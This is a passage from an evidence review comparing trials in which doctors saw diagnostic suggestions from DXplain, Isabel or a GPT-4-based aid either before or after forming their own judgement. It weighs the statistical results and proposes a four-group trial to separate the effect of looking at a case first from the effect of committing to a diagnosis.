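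The strongest evidence against the remedy comes from a randomised trial with 297 general practitioners in England. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) describes how each doctor diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The doctors read a short introduction to each patient, then asked for any further findings they wanted. For every patient, an illness more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms. One patient had a pulmonary embolism that the doctor could mistake for a chest infection, much like the patient in the invented case.

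The control group saw no list of possible diagnoses. Doctors in the early group saw one after the introduction, before they could ask any questions. It stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, and they could bring it back at any time. Doctors in the late group first asked their questions and recorded a diagnosis and a treatment plan. They then saw the diagnoses that their questions had not ruled out, and could ask more questions and change their diagnosis and plan.

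| Group | Correct diagnoses | Odds of a correct diagnosis compared with no list (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 63% | – |
| List before questions | 69% | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) |
| List after a recorded diagnosis | 65% | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37) |

Doctors who saw the list early did better than doctors who saw none. If an early list caused fixation, they should have done worse, especially in cases where the obvious diagnosis was wrong. Doctors who first examined the patient and committed to a diagnosis, as the remedy recommends, gained little or nothing from the same kind of list.

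Kostopoulou and colleagues attribute this to how quickly doctors form hypotheses. A doctor thinks of a few diagnoses within seconds of hearing the complaint, and these determine what she asks and how she interprets the answers. An early list can add an embolism to the diagnoses she is considering while she is still choosing her questions. If the list appears late, she may already have asked only about infection and explained away whatever did not fit.

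The trial provides only partial support for this explanation. Doctors in the three groups asked similar numbers of questions and took similar amounts of time, but the researchers did not report whether the early group asked different questions. They also did not directly test the difference between the early and late groups. The confidence intervals for the two groups' accuracy imply an advantage of 4 percentage points for the early group, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 9, so an early list may be no better than a late one.

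The content of the lists also limits what the trial can show about AI aids. The lists came from DXplain, a diagnostic program, and two general practitioners checked them. Every list given to the early group contained the correct diagnosis, so the trial could not measure the harm from a list that omits it. Suppose that an early list raises accuracy by 6 points when it includes the correct diagnosis, as in the trial, and lowers it by 20 points when it does not. The 20 points are hypothetical, because nobody has measured this harm. With these figures, the list would have to include the correct diagnosis for at least 77% of patients to improve accuracy overall.

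The lists were also long, with 17 diagnoses on average, and randomly ordered, so they reminded doctors of many possibilities without favouring one. An aid that opens with "pneumonia, 68%" does favour one diagnosis, and the trial provides no evidence that seeing a favoured diagnosis early is harmless.

### Isabel before or after the full case

Isabel is a commercial program that lists possible diagnoses from a few typed symptoms. In *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) compared early and late use of Isabel by 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practising physicians, who worked through 16 written cases. Everyone first listed possible diagnoses based on the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The early group then used Isabel, revised their lists, read the rest of the case and revised again. The late group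 read the rest of the case and revised their lists before using Isabel.

The table shows how often a participant's list included the correct diagnosis. The column for the full case without Isabel shows the late group's results just before they used the program.

| | Full case, without Isabel | Final list, Isabel used early | Final list, Isabel used late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 13% | 24% | 26% |
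| Residents | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Practising physicians | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Everyone | 21% | 25% | 30% |

Here the late group did better by 5 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. Early use seems to have helped students a great deal and practising physicians hardly at all. However, that comparison is between different people, and a test of whether the advantage of late use varied with experience found no clear effect.

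Late users had an advantage unrelated to confirmation bias. They could enter symptoms from the complete case, while early users had only the complaint. For example, "breathless, sharp pain on breathing, swollen leg" gives a program far more information than "breathless" alone. Early users also could not use Isabel again after reading the rest of the case, although a doctor in a clinic could.

Participants in the early group evidently kept removing candidates and adding correct ones after they had seen Isabel's suggestions, which is some evidence against fixation. Their lists grew from 5.6 diagnoses to 8.0 after they used the program, then shrank to 7.1 after they read the full case, while the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis rose from 19% to 25%.

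Both groups in the Isabel study formed their own ideas before seeing the program's list. Sibbald and colleagues therefore compared a brief first look at the case with a complete one, whereas the case-first thesis is about how people who look at the case first differ from people who see the output from the start.

### A language model as first or second opinion

Language models can respond to what the doctor has written, which creates a new problem for having doctors examine the case first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. Between December 2024 and January 2025, each doctor worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose a final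 diagnosis, and proposed next steps.

In one group, 27 doctors pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, 43 doctors answered with ordinary reference works, pasted their answers in along with the case, and then read the AI's analysis. For both groups, the program also produced a table that compared the doctor's diagnoses with its own and criticised each one.

| | Average score |
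|---|---|
| Doctors using ordinary references | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% interval about −2 to 8). Doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher on the part covering the final diagnosis and next steps (interval about 1 to 16). That part matters most to a patient, so this result also counts against the case-first order. It is less secure than the overall comparison because the researchers examined several parts of the score. They describe the whole trial as exploratory.

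The AI's advice was less independent in the second-opinion group. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently of the doctor's answers, but its input included those answers, and they often influenced its output. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the second-opinion cases and 3% of the first-opinion cases. Its suggested next steps overlapped completely with the doctor's in 52% of the second-opinion cases and 24% of the first-opinion cases.

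A doctor who wrote "pneumonia" first would therefore often see pneumonia again in the AI's analysis, and might take this as confirmation of her independent judgement even though that judgement had partly shaped the analysis. The trial changed both whether the doctor judged the case before seeing the AI's analysis and whether the AI received her judgement before producing it, so it cannot separate the two effects. Another trial could easily separate them by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, then showing her the analysis after she has recorded that answer.

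In Everett and colleagues' trial, the second-opinion group's scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the doctors read the AI's analysis. The researchers did not report results separately for cases where the AI was wrong, so the trial does not show which order better protected doctors from the AI's mistakes.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in much more than the order of events.

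| Experiment | What people recorded before the output appeared | Could the output lead them astray? | Which order did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Two-step group: a judgement on each finding | Yes, the AI was wrong on 6% of findings | AI first by about 1 point, which could be chance |
| Buçinca and colleagues | An answer, in one of the three forcing designs | Yes, the AI was wrong on 25% of meals | Forcing designs when the AI was wrong, no clear difference overall |
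| Kostopoulou and colleagues | Late group: one diagnosis and a plan | Hardly, as the early list always included the right diagnosis | Early list, though without a direct test against the late one |
| Sibbald and colleagues | Both groups: a list of diagnoses | Yes, Isabel's database held every correct diagnosis, but a particular list could omit it | Late list |
| Everett and colleagues | Second-opinion group: a complete answer | Yes, although the AI alone scored close to 90% | AI first on final diagnosis and next steps, no clear difference overall |

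Much of the pattern follows from how often the output was helpful. Seeing good advice early usually helps people, as it did LeBlanc's students. The general practitioners' lists always included the right answer, so seeing one early could help a great deal and was unlikely to mislead. In the meal experiment, the AI was wrong a quarter of the time and people usually followed its wrong advice, so the forcing designs had many errors to prevent.

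The user's skill matters for the same reason. People in the meal experiment found the right ingredient only 42% of the time without help, so holding on to their own answers often meant keeping a wrong one. The radiologists were almost as accurate as their AI, and the order made little difference to their accuracy.

The outputs also drew on different amounts of information. The general practitioners' early list depended only on the patient's background and complaint, so showing it early did not make it less accurate. Isabel's suggestions could use the full case only if the user waited. A result in favour of late use may therefore mean that the program gave better advice later, rather than that users had reasoned better beforehand.

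The experiments also measured success differently. Kostopoulou and colleagues gave credit only if the doctor's final choice was correct, whereas Sibbald and colleagues gave credit if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the participant's list. A participant who used Isabel late could keep pneumonia at the top, add the correct diagnosis of embolism at the bottom, and count as having improved. A general practitioner who saw the late list could improve her score only by replacing her first diagnosis. That difference alone might explain why a late list helped in one trial but did not clearly help in the other.

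### When a recorded answer becomes one to defend

The main objection to asking a doctor for a provisional judgement is that she may defend it against the AI, and so fixate on her own hypothesis instead of the AI's. That would fit Bashkirova and Krpan's finding that clinicians accept an AI's recommendation more readily when it matches their first diagnosis.

The best evidence for the objection is that the radiologists kept 95% of their judgements when the AI disagreed. The general practitioners' small gain from a list shown late also supports it. But people might keep an answer for other reasons. The radiologists had to return to findings they had already finished with to change their minds, and some thought that the AI was often wrong. Neither experiment included people who examined the case for as long without recording anything, so neither can show that recording a judgement made people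 stubborn.

Other experiments show that people do revise what they have recorded. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, a 2006 study of Isabel, participants wrote down their diagnoses, tests and treatments before using the program. After using it, they added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 case episodes and dropped important tests they had planned in 44. In McDuff's trial with a language model, clinicians also improved lists they had first written unaided.

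These results answer only part of the objection, because a doctor can add a diagnosis to a list without admitting that her favourite is wrong. Participants in the 2006 study deleted no clinically significant diagnosis after using Isabel. They may have been right to keep them all, but the study provides no evidence that the program led anyone to abandon a hypothesis. It does suggest that asking doctors for several possibilities instead of a single answer would be a simple precaution. A doctor who has written "pneumonia, perhaps embolism" can later favour embolism without contradicting herself.

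How the AI presents its disagreement may also matter. The radiologists saw only scores and red triangles, whereas the doctors who used the language model as a second opinion read a criticism of each of their diagnoses and were instructed to either keep or revise their answers. All 14 doctors who did not then discuss the case with the AI still changed their answers in some way. Revising may have been easier for them because the AI's list so often included their own diagnoses.

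The closest test of looking at a case without committing to an answer is the meal experiment's comparison of the update and wait designs. People in the update design had to record an answer, while those in the wait design had 30 seconds to look at the meal and recorded nothing. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the forcing designs on any measure. This is mild evidence against the claims that recording an answer makes people defend it and that people need to record one to benefit from looking first.

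The comparison was too small to settle either point. The number of answers analysed implies about 44 people per design, each of whom saw three meals that the AI got wrong. With so few answers, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 15 percentage points or more. The researchers expected the people who waited to choose an answer in their heads and then check whether the AI's explanation supported it. If they did, they had a hypothesis of their own to defend, even though they never wrote it down.

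A better test would divide doctors into four groups. One group would see the AI's output from the start. The other three would first spend the same minimum time with the case, and then record either nothing, one diagnosis, or a list of diagnoses with a probability for each. All four groups would see the same mixture of right and wrong advice, which the AI would prepare without access to the doctors' answers.

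If committing to a diagnosis makes doctors reject right advice, those who record one diagnosis should reject it more often than those who only look at the case first, and those who record a list should fall in between. If all three groups reject right advice equally often, and more often than doctors who see the output from the start, the early look is the cause, and removing the form would not help. The test would also show whether looking without recording is enough to protect doctors from wrong advice. If so, designers could drop the recording step and keep that protection.
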